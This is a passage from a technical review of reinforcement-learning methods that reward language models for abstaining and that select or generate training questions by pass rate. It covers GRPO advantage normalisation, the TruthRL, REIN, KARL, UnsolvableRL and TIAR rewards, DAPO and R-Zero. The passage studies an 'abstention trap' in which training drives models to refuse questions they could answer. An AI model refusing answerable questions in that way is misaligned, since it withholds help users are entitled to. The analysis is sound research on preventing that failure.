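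TIAR avoids the coupling by computing the advantages from the fixed rewards before adding 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention's advantage. In the example, the right answer stays at +2.12, the wrong answers stay at −0.71, and each abstention rises from +0.71 to +1.37.

The advantages now sum to +1.33 instead of zero. This doesn't bias the extra term, because an abstaining attempt doesn't contribute to p̂, so its bonus depends only on the other attempts. But no baseline is subtracted from the bonus, which makes the updates noisier. For example, if seven attempts abstain, the eighth determines whether training strongly encourages or strongly discourages all seven abstentions. If the eighth is wrong, each abstention gets 0.38 + 1 = +1.38, and the group's advantages sum to +7. If it is right, each abstention gets −1.38, and the sum is −7.

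The bonus, 1 − 2p̂, is also in units of reward, while the advantage it is added to has been divided by the group's standard deviation and is therefore in standard deviations. In the group with one right answer, five wrong and two abstentions, adding 0.67 to the advantage is equivalent to adding 0.47 to the abstention reward while holding the mean and standard deviation fixed. In the group with seven abstentions, adding 1 is equivalent to adding only 0.33. The strength of the correction therefore varies between groups, and the derivation of 1 − 2p̂ provides no reason for it to.

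### How abstention feeds on itself

UnsolvableRL divides the number of right answers by the size of the whole group, so refusals count as failures. Suppose the model is right half the time when it answers, with τ = 0.8 and λ = 1. If it answers on every attempt, β is 0.5 and a refusal earns 0.3, less than the 0.5 that answering earns on average. If it refuses on half the attempts, β falls to 0.25 and a refusal earns 0.55, so refusing is the better choice. More refusals lower β and raise the reward for refusing, even though the model is no worse at the question.

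The zero-success rules have the same weakness. When p = 0.1, 16 attempts produce no right answer 18.5% of the time, and REIN then rewards every abstention on a question the model can sometimes solve. If eight of the 16 attempts abstain, only eight can succeed, and the chance of no right answer rises to 43%. It rises to 81% if 14 abstain.

The entries below, calculated from the reward formulas, show how far this can move the threshold. Each is the value of p below which abstaining earns more than answering, before any normalisation, given how many of the other attempts abstain. The calculation uses λ = 1 and a large group for UnsolvableRL, and groups of 16 for REIN and KARL.

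| Reward | No others abstain | Half abstain | 90% abstain | Nearly all abstain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthRL | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 − 2p̂ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| UnsolvableRL, τ = 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| UnsolvableRL, τ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| REIN | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| KARL | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Leaving abstentions out of p̂, as TIAR does, keeps the threshold for abstaining fixed. KARL's threshold changes the most. If the other 15 attempts are all abstentions, another abstention is certain to receive a reward of +1, while an answer receives 2p − 1 on average. Even a model that would be right 90% of the time does better by abstaining.

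If all the attempts abstain, p̂ is 0/0, so the pass rate is undefined. TIAR skips such groups. The other rules give every attempt the same reward, so the group provides no training signal. A model that abstains on a question 95% of the time produces an all-abstaining group of eight 66% of the time, which leaves few chances during training to find out that the model could have answered.

Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap and observed it with the fixed reward. After training with that reward, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.0% of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and answered 11.9% correctly. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, the same model trained with the same reward abstained on 51.5% of that test and answered 23.5% correctly. How often a model abstains evidently depends on other training details as well as the reward.

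To avoid this problem in their own method, Gao and colleagues train the model in two stages. In the first, some questions use a plain 0/1 reward, under which a group of wrong answers and abstentions produces no update. The rest use the group-dependent reward, so that the model doesn't lose the ability to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the group-dependent reward.

A bonus has an effect only if it differs between attempts in a group. If every attempt gets a bonus of 1 because the group abstained about as often as it would have failed, the mean reward also rises by 1, so the bonus cancels and no advantage changes. Yang, Zeng and Li add a bonus for finding the passage that contains the answer, which doesn't cancel because attempts find different passages. Two attempts that find the same passages get the same bonus whether they answer or abstain, so it doesn't change the threshold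 between answering and abstaining.

### A penalty that disappears in the division

Rewards for abstention can also go wrong when they don't depend on the group. Yang, Zeng and Li wanted a search agent that would attempt most answerable questions, so they set the penalty for a wrong answer to only 0.1. By the formula above, the agent should then answer whenever p exceeds 9%. They prove that the size of the penalty has no effect in groups without a right answer. In those groups, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both proportional to the penalty, so it cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and a penalty of 0.1 has the same effect as a penalty of 10.

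The size of the problem is clearest in a group of eight with one abstention and seven answers:

| Right among the seven answers | Advantage of abstaining, centring only | Advantage of abstaining after division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.09 | +2.65 |
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| 2 | −0.19 | −0.40 |
| 3 | −0.33 | −0.62 |

Division multiplies the push towards abstaining by 30 when all seven answers are wrong, but multiplies the push against it by less than 3 when one is right. Suppose p is 0.2. Answering earns 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12 on average, so the model should answer. With centring only, the average advantage of abstaining is −0.11, so training correctly discourages it. With division, the average advantage is +0.29, so training encourages the model to abstain when it should answer. In groups like this one, division raises the threshold below which training encourages abstention from 9% to about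 25%.

The experiments showed the same pattern. With division, abstention on answerable questions reached 61% to 79% within 50 updates. With centring only, raising the penalty gradually increased abstention. At penalties of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, abstention on questions without evidence was 31.3%, 40.6%, 42.2% and 44.9%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

TruthRL mostly avoids this problem because its reward and penalty are equal in size. Swapping the right and wrong answers in a group therefore flips the sign of the abstention's advantage without changing its size, so the threshold stays at 0.5 even with division.

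A model whose abstention rate can be adjusted may still abstain on the wrong questions. The trained Qwen agent abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and on 27.8% when it was available. For the Llama 3.1 agent, the figures were 52.5% and 25.0%. Some of the needless abstentions may have occurred because searches failed to find the available evidence.

### Fixed and moving thresholds in UnsolvableRL

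Peng and colleagues argue that τ has to rise during training. They reason that once the model's accuracy β exceeds a fixed τ, refusing earns a negative reward while answering never does, so the model stops refusing and makes up answers to difficult problems. But β is measured within a single question's group, so getting better at easy problems doesn't change β on a hard one, where refusing can still earn a positive reward.

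They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using 12 attempts per question. An answer of "unsolvable" earned +1 on a contradictory problem and −0.5 on a solvable one. In the main runs, τ was to rise from 0.4 to 1.0 over 400 updates, so it had reached 0.88 when training ended after 320. Results for the larger model were:

| Qwen3-4B | Solvable problems solved | Contradictory problems flagged | Average of the two | Refused |
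| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 43.4% | 38.8% | 41.1% | 5.9% |
| Fixed τ = 0.4 | 66.1% | 90.6% | 78.4% | 4.4% |
| Rising τ | 69.4% | 87.5% | 78.6% | 6.9% |

The rising threshold improved the average by 0.2 points and the refusal rate by 2.5 points. Each version had a single training run, so this is very weak evidence that a fixed threshold fails. But in shorter tests of 40 updates, raising τ from 0.4 to 1.0 increased refusals from 9.2% to 16.3% and lowered average accuracy from 61.4% to 58.9%.

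Nearly all the final model's refusals came on two kinds of graph puzzle, where it refused 26.8% and 19.0% of the time. It never refused on competition mathematics, though it failed to solve 30% of the solvable problems and failed to identify 60% of the contradictory ones. The untrained model never refused on those problems either. As with stated confidences, a reward can't reinforce refusals that the model never samples, so the reward's formula may matter less than whether the model samples any.

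The penalty for wrongly calling a problem unsolvable had a much larger effect. Suppose the model solves only 10% of solvable problems and assigns probability u to a problem being contradictory. Attempting the problem earns an expected reward of 0.1(1 − u), and flagging it earns u − 0.5(1 − u), so attempting is better if u is below 0.375. Without the penalty, the limit would be 0.09, and the model would flag almost every problem. But when the training questions included no contradictory ones, every flag was a false alarm and was penalized, and the smaller model's detection rate fell from 68.8% to 4.2%.

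Peng and colleagues also compared their refusal reward with TruthRL's. They used a version without contradictory training problems or the penalty, so the comparison mainly tests the refusal reward. The smaller model's average accuracy was 45.5% with their reward and 39.0% with TruthRL's, and its refusal rates were 10.6% and 18.6%. The larger model's accuracies were almost equal, at 60.2% and 59.6%, with refusal rates of 7.9% and 11.8%.

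### Zero-success rewards against the fixed reward

REIN has the cleanest test of a group-dependent reward, because Huang and colleagues added its parts one at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and measured these results on new problems from the same set:

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No abstention reward | 84.6% | 15.2% | 0.2% |
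| TruthRL's fixed reward | 80.6% | 12.1% | 7.3% |
| Group-dependent abstention reward | 84.3% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| The same, with training to judge its own drafts | 85.0% | 8.8% | 6.2% |

The group-dependent reward lowered the share of wrong answers by 6 points and the share of right answers by only 0.3 points. The fixed reward led to slightly more abstentions, more wrong answers and fewer right ones than the group-dependent reward. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method answered about as many questions as TruthRL (90.4% and 90.7%) on average over GSM8K and three tests of other kinds, and got 4.1 points more of all questions right. It abstained more on harder problems, from 3.2% on the easiest level of the MATH competition problems to 31.8% on the hardest.

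Huang and colleagues judged the abstentions by sampling 64 attempts at each question. Depending on the test, 78% to 83% of the abstentions were on questions where all 64 attempts failed, so about a fifth were on questions the model could solve at least occasionally. The model abstained on 66% to 73% of the questions where all 64 attempts failed.

Larger groups identified these questions more accurately. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the group's estimate rose from 78.4% with four attempts to 84.2% with eight and 89.7% with 16. The share of questions answered was 95.8% with groups of four and 93.8% with groups of 16. This difference is harder to explain, because a small group fails completely more often, so it should reward abstention more often and produce a more cautious model.

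Huang and colleagues also report supplementary results for a DeepSeek model, but all twelve of its scores before training are identical to those of Llama 3.1 8B. This looks like a copying error, so the improvements reported for the DeepSeek model have no reliable baseline.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions and tested it on that set and three others:

| Test | KARL: right / wrong | TruthRL: right / wrong | Break-even penalty |
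| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 42.7% / 16.7% | 34.9% / 11.5% | 1.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 67.9% / 8.6% | 61.4% / 6.3% | 2.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 57.7% / 9.5% | 39.0% / 4.0% | 3.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 80.0% / 10.9% | 71.9% / 10.0% | 9.0 |

KARL gave more right answers and more wrong ones than TruthRL. The last column shows the penalty for a wrong answer, relative to the value of a right one, above which TruthRL scores higher. At the penalty of 1 that TruthRL uses, KARL scores higher on all four tests. But KARL's first training stage gives it extra training in answering, so the gain may come from the two stages as much as from the reward.

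### TIAR's single training run

Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 factual questions, using eight attempts per question and 20 updates. They tested both models on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions, some of which a model should decline because, for example, they rest on a false premise or omit necessary information.

With Llama, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would win on at least 17 of 31 by chance about 36% of the time. TIAR had higher accuracy on 11 of 24 datasets, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the fixed reward.

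Each result comes from a single run, and a test of different bonus sizes suggests that runs can vary widely. On FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, accuracy was 54% with no bonus, 37% with 0.3 of the full bonus, 56% with half of it and 55% with all of it. Pan and colleagues conclude that a small bonus makes training unstable, but an unlucky run would explain the drop to 37% just as well. If one run can lower a score by 17 points, a difference of a point or two between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

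The grader adds more uncertainty. Llama 3.1 8B graded both the training attempts and the test answers, and AbstentionBench reports that it agreed with human markers 82.3% of the time. The bonus and the benchmark also measure different things. All 656 training questions had answers, so p̂ measured whether the model could answer them, while most of the benchmark's categories test whether the model can tell if the question itself is sound.

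### Choosing between the two kinds of reward

The results somewhat favour group-dependent rewards, but they don't show that depending on the group is what helps. REIN's reward did clearly better than the fixed one in a controlled comparison on one dataset. KARL's advantage can't be separated from the effect of its training stages, UnsolvableRL's advantage nearly vanished in the larger model, and TIAR's could be due to chance.

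All four comparisons also used the fixed reward with a single penalty of 1, which makes abstaining the better choice when the model's chance of being right is below 50%. REIN's rule puts this threshold at about 4% when few attempts abstain, and KARL's puts it at about 13% with groups of 16, so both would be expected to produce more right answers than TruthRL, as they did. A fixed penalty of 0.15 would also put the threshold at 13%. None of the four comparisons tried a lower penalty without dividing by the standard deviation, the setting in which Yang, Zeng and Li found that the penalty worked as intended.

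Until someone runs that comparison, a fixed reward with centring only is the safer default when the harm from a wrong answer is known. Its threshold depends on that harm and doesn't change as the model abstains more often. A zero-success reward suits training a model to keep answering any question it has a real chance of solving, even if most of its answers to that question are wrong. It requires large groups and monitoring of the abstention rate during training, because each abstention leaves fewer answers for judging whether the model could have solved the question.

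## Choosing and writing training questions by pass rate

Rewarding abstention gets some use out of questions a model can't solve, but it is more common to train on different questions. Researchers use pass rates to choose questions from existing collections and, more recently, to train models that write new ones.

### Why training favours middling pass rates

Without the division by the standard deviation, a question's average update is proportional to p(1 − p) times the contrast between its right and wrong attempts. If this contrast is similar across questions, the average update from a group at p = 0.05 is about a fifth as large as from a group at p = 0.5 with the same number of attempts. Much of this reduction comes from groups whose attempts are all right or all wrong, since they produce no update.

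Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, give a more formal argument. They cite a lower bound on the distance between the current model and the best one that training could reach:

distance ≥ p(1 − p)/(2β²)

β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the bound is largest at p = 0.5. But the inequality doesn't hold in general. With 0/1 rewards, the distance is exactly log(1 − p + p × e^(1/β)) − p/β, which is close to the bound only when β is large. At β = 0.01, the penalty used in R-Zero, the distance is about 49 at p = 0.5 and 88 at p = 0.1, so the model has more to learn from the harder question. A small group of attempts reveals little about very hard or very easy questions, which is the better reason to prefer middling pass rates.

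### Filtering questions before training

The simplest method is to measure every question's pass rate once and keep the questions in a chosen range. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that keeps questions with two to five correct attempts in eight. For Koyluoglu's collection of mathematics problems, this requires generating about 304,000 answers before training starts.

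Eight attempts make for a leaky filter:

| True pass rate p | chance of two to five correct in eight |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.75 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 4% |

A 6% error rate matters when most of the collection is too hard. Suppose 9,000 questions have p = 0.05 and 1,000 have p = 0.4. The filter keeps about 515 of the harder questions and 844 of the easier ones, so 38% of the selected questions are too hard.

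The filter also removes useful questions. A question with p = 0.1 often fails all eight attempts, and Labiad and colleagues' model solved 19% of the problems it had failed on every attempt when it tried them again. Xiong and colleagues found that a small Qwen2.5 mathematics model solved 26.5% of a set of problems with one attempt each and 81.3% with 256. They conclude that all-failed groups mostly reflect too few attempts rather than impossible questions. That is probably right for many questions, but acting on it can take many attempts. At p = 0.005, a model needs about 138 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

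Xiong and colleagues instead give hard questions more attempts. They maximise the average of log p rather than the average of p, where p is a question's pass rate, which multiplies the question's weight by 1/p. One version assigns attempts in proportion to 1/√p̂, where p̂ is the estimated pass rate, and applies the remaining factor of 1/√p̂ to the advantages. A question with an estimated pass rate of 0.04 then gets four times as many attempts as one at 0.64, within set limits. This version estimates pass rates from running counts that gradually discount old results, with a prior that keeps the estimates above zero. Another version keeps sampling until it has enough correct answers. They report that training progressed up to twice as fast as with GRPO for the same total number of attempts.

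Drawing questions in proportion to p̂(1 − p̂) has nearly the opposite effect, because the update already contains a factor of p(1 − p) and this weighting squares it. The influence of a question at p = 0.1 falls from 36% to 13% of that of a question at p = 0.5. A question that the model happens to fail on every attempt also gets a weight of zero, so it is never drawn again unless the trainer remeasures its pass rate.

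### Discarding silent groups during training

*DAPO* (2025) filters during training instead. Its dynamic sampling method makes 16 attempts per question, discards silent groups, in which every attempt gets the same reward, and refills the batch until it holds 512 mixed groups. The pass rates are always current, but the discarded attempts use compute. If a share s of groups is silent, the trainer must sample 1/(1 − s) groups on average to get one mixed group, which is 1.8 when 44% are silent and 3.2 when 69% are.

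*DAPO* argues that this need not slow training much, because the time for each step depends mainly on the longest answers. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, adding several changes to GRPO one after another. Dynamic sampling came last and raised the score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain. But the test is small, and each change's gain might have been different if the changes had been added in another order.

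Results were less favourable in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), which used groups of eight. Accuracy with dynamic sampling peaked at around 75 updates, after which training without it did better. The paper suggests that dynamic sampling can remove all the correct answers to a question and leave only inferior ones. This can't happen under DAPO's rule, which keeps or discards whole groups, so either the result has another cause or the implementation differed from DAPO's.

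*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on dynamic sampling by giving extra weight to the rare correct answers in mixed groups on hard questions. The change takes fewer than 30 lines of code, but it also amplifies lucky guesses.

### Predicting which questions will become useful

Two questions with the same pass rate are equally likely to produce a silent group now, but one may soon become solvable while the other stays out of reach. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, try to tell them apart with a short trial run. Their method, Aperture, has four steps:

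1. Train a copy of the model on 512 randomly chosen questions for six passes.
2. Make four attempts at every question with the original model and four with the trained copy.
3. Estimate each pass rate as (k + 0.5)/5, where k is the number of correct attempts. Call the two estimates p₀ and p₁.
4. Score each question, then draw questions for the main run partly at random and partly according to the score.

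For groups of size G, the score is

[1 − p₁ᴳ − (1 − p₁)ᴳ] × [(1 − p₀)ᴳ − (1 − p₁)ᴳ]

and any negative score becomes zero. The first factor is the chance of a mixed group after the trial run. The second is the fall in the chance that every attempt fails. The table compares this score with a simpler one that rewards gains in accuracy, (1 − p₀)(p₁ − p₀):

| Change in pass rate | Aperture, G = 8 | accuracy-gain score |
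| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.412 | 0.143 |
| 0.25 to 0.55 | 0.097 | 0.225 |
| 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.001 | 0.166 |

Aperture strongly favors the question that has just become solvable. The last question gains the most accuracy, but it already produced groups with both correct and incorrect attempts, and soon most of its groups will be all correct.

The main experiments trained Qwen3 models on 17,398 mathematics problems with groups of eight. Accuracy is the average over six tests and three runs:

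| Method | accuracy, 1.7B model | mixed groups, 1.7B model | accuracy, 4B model | groups generated per update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform choice | 37.7% | 45.8% | 48.1% | 1.00 |
| Dynamic sampling | 38.5% | 47.1% | 48.7% | 1.48 |
| Aperture | 39.5% | 60.7% | 49.7% | 1.02 |
| Both | 40.1% | 62.8% | 50.2% | 1.23 |

The last column is relative to uniform choice and leaves out the trial run and the scoring, which together used another 14.7% of the main run's attempts. Even counting those, Aperture reached the best accuracy of uniform training with roughly 15% fewer attempts for the smaller model and 22% fewer for the larger one.

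Dynamic sampling worked differently here than in DAPO. When every attempt in a group got the same reward, the trainer tried the same question up to four more times before dropping it. The reported average of 1.48 groups per question doesn't fit that rule. If only 47.1% of the generated groups were mixed and every dropped question used five groups, the average must have been at least 1.7.

Simpler scores produced part of the gain. The smaller model reached 38.4% with weighting only by the chance of a mixed group after the trial run, which ranks questions in the same order as p₁(1 − p₁), and 38.8% with the accuracy-gain score. These differences are small compared with the variation between the three uniform runs, which ranged from 36.9% to 38.3%.

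To test whether the score adds anything to the current pass rate, Ellison and colleagues sorted the questions into thirds by p₀ and split each third into high-scoring and low-scoring halves. They trained a separate model on each half. In the hardest third, the model trained on the high-scoring half reached 40.1% accuracy and the other reached 32.8%. The models trained on high-scoring halves also did better in the other two thirds, and in all three thirds of a set of logic puzzles.

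This is good evidence that the score finds useful questions, but weaker evidence that it predicts change. Four attempts give only a rough estimate of the original pass rate, so four more improve that estimate, even if they come from the trained copy. Suppose the trial run changed nothing, and that some questions with no correct attempts at first had p = 0.2 while others had p = 0. After the second four attempts, 59% of the first group would have a positive score, and none of the second would. A second set of attempts by the original model would show how much of the benefit comes from better measurement alone.

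The noise also makes the score less reliable. If a question's pass rate stays at 0.1 after training, there is still a 24% chance that the trained copy gets more of its four attempts right than the original model, which gives the question a positive score by chance.

The scores gradually went out of date. Their rank correlation with freshly computed scores was 0.84 a quarter of the way through training and 0.61 at the end. Scores from the 1.7-billion-parameter model were still partly useful for the 4-billion-parameter model, which reached 49.0% with them. Aperture didn't help on questions the model already solved at least 80% of the time. Accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 74.2% for uniform choice.

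### Rewarding a model for writing questions

A fixed collection eventually runs out of questions of the right difficulty. Several methods therefore train a model to write questions that another model, or the same model in a different role, answers correctly only some of the time.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, reward the question writer according to the solver's observed pass rate p̂:

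reward = 0 if p̂ is 0 or 1, and 1 − p̂ otherwise

R-Zero uses

reward = 1 − 2 × |p̂ − 1/2|

where p̂ is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer, because there is no answer key.

| p̂ | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's expected reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest for questions with a true pass rate p of about 0.26. The formula gives more reward the lower the estimated pass rate p̂ is, but none if p̂ is zero. Because p̂ is estimated from only eight attempts, very hard questions usually get no reward, as the model tends to fail all eight. With more attempts, the reward would be highest for harder questions.

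In R-Zero, p̂ can't be 0, because at least one attempt always agrees with the most common answer. If ten attempts give ten different answers, p̂ is 0.1 and the writer's reward is still 0.2.

### Questions with answers a computer can check

In Absolute Zero, one model both writes and solves programming tasks. Each task is to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A Python interpreter runs each proposed program to obtain the correct output and rejects programs that crash or give different results when run twice. Many programs could fit the examples in the third kind of task, so the writer adds a description, and the interpreter checks the solution against examples the solver has not seen.

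This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%, without human-written training questions. The best comparable model trained on human-curated questions scored 48.6%.

The reward for writing questions explains only a small part of the improvement. Training raised the average for the general version of the same model from 39.8% to 46.8%, but the average still reached 45.4% when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the question writer to follow its prompt. Showing the writer a changing selection of earlier tasks and asking for something different mattered more, since the average fell to 43.8% without those examples.

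### Agreement in place of a correct answer

R-Zero starts with two copies of a model, a question writer and a solver, and trains them in rounds:

1. The writer learns to produce questions that earn a high reward from the current solver.
2. It writes 8,000 candidate questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
3. The system keeps questions on which three to seven answers match the most common one, which becomes the answer key.
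4. The solver trains on these questions with GRPO, and the next round begins.

A separate penalty reduces the writer's reward if a batch contains many similar questions.

After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 42.6% to 49.9% on seven mathematics tests and from 26.3% to 31.2% on three tests of general reasoning. The abstract reports a gain of 7.5 points for general reasoning, but the detailed results show 4.8. Training on questions from an untrained writer raised the mathematics score to only 45.0%, so training the writer helped more here than in Absolute Zero. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 48.6% before training, 52.1% with an untrained writer and 53.7% with a trained one.

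The weakness is that the most common answer can be wrong. Suppose five of ten attempts answer 36, three answer 40 and two give other answers. R-Zero gives the writer the maximum reward and uses 36 as the answer key. If the right answer is 40, training makes the solver less likely to give it.

Huang and colleagues checked the 4-billion-parameter model's answer keys with two stronger models:

| Round | keys correct according to GPT-4o | keys correct according to Gemini | solver's mathematics score |
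| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4% |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| 4 | not tested | 42.2% | 46.5% |

The two checkers differ by 8 to 14 points, more than sampling error would explain with 200 and 500 questions, so the exact accuracy is uncertain. Both show a steady decline, with the solver's most common answer wrong more often as the questions got harder. Using one model for both roles made this worse, and the same kind of check rated only 32.6% of keys correct in round 3.

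The solver's score also fell in the fourth round. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong keys are the main cause. They point out that a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round, when 70.6% of its keys were correct, while the larger model kept improving until only 48.8% of its keys were correct. But each model's decline began while it trained on the next round's keys, which were 53.4% correct for the smaller model and 42.2% correct for the larger one. That gap is about 11 percentage points, compared with about 22 in their comparison. Huang and colleagues propose that training on self-written questions also reduces variety and amplifies a model's existing biases.

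Any of these methods can favor faulty questions. If a question has two reasonable interpretations and the solver chooses each half the time, agreement is 0.5 and R-Zero's reward is at its maximum. Similarly, if a question from an existing collection has a wrong answer key that matches a mistake the model makes in 30% of attempts, its observed pass rate is about 0.3 and most filters will keep it. Faulty questions may also become more common among those selected as training goes on. As the model learns to solve the sound questions, their pass rates rise above the middle range, while those of ambiguous questions can stay there.

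R-Zero's filter removes some faulty questions, since very low agreement among the solver's answers often means a question is unclear. With the 4-billion-parameter model, leaving out the filter lowered the mathematics score from 49.1% to 47.4% and the general-reasoning score from 31.2% to 26.7%. Leaving out the penalty for similar questions instead lowered them to 45.8% and 28.7%. But a filter based on agreement can't detect when the solver usually gives the same wrong answer to a clear question.

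Later systems change the reward or the setup around it. *Agent0* adds tools and multi-step tasks, *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the writer and solver, and *G-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to open-ended text. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) criticizes R-Zero's reward. It aims to train a model to use tools to answer questions about images, but a solver can be unsure about a question that doesn't require a tool. A middling pass rate shows that the solver is inconsistent, but not whether practice on the question would teach it the intended skill.
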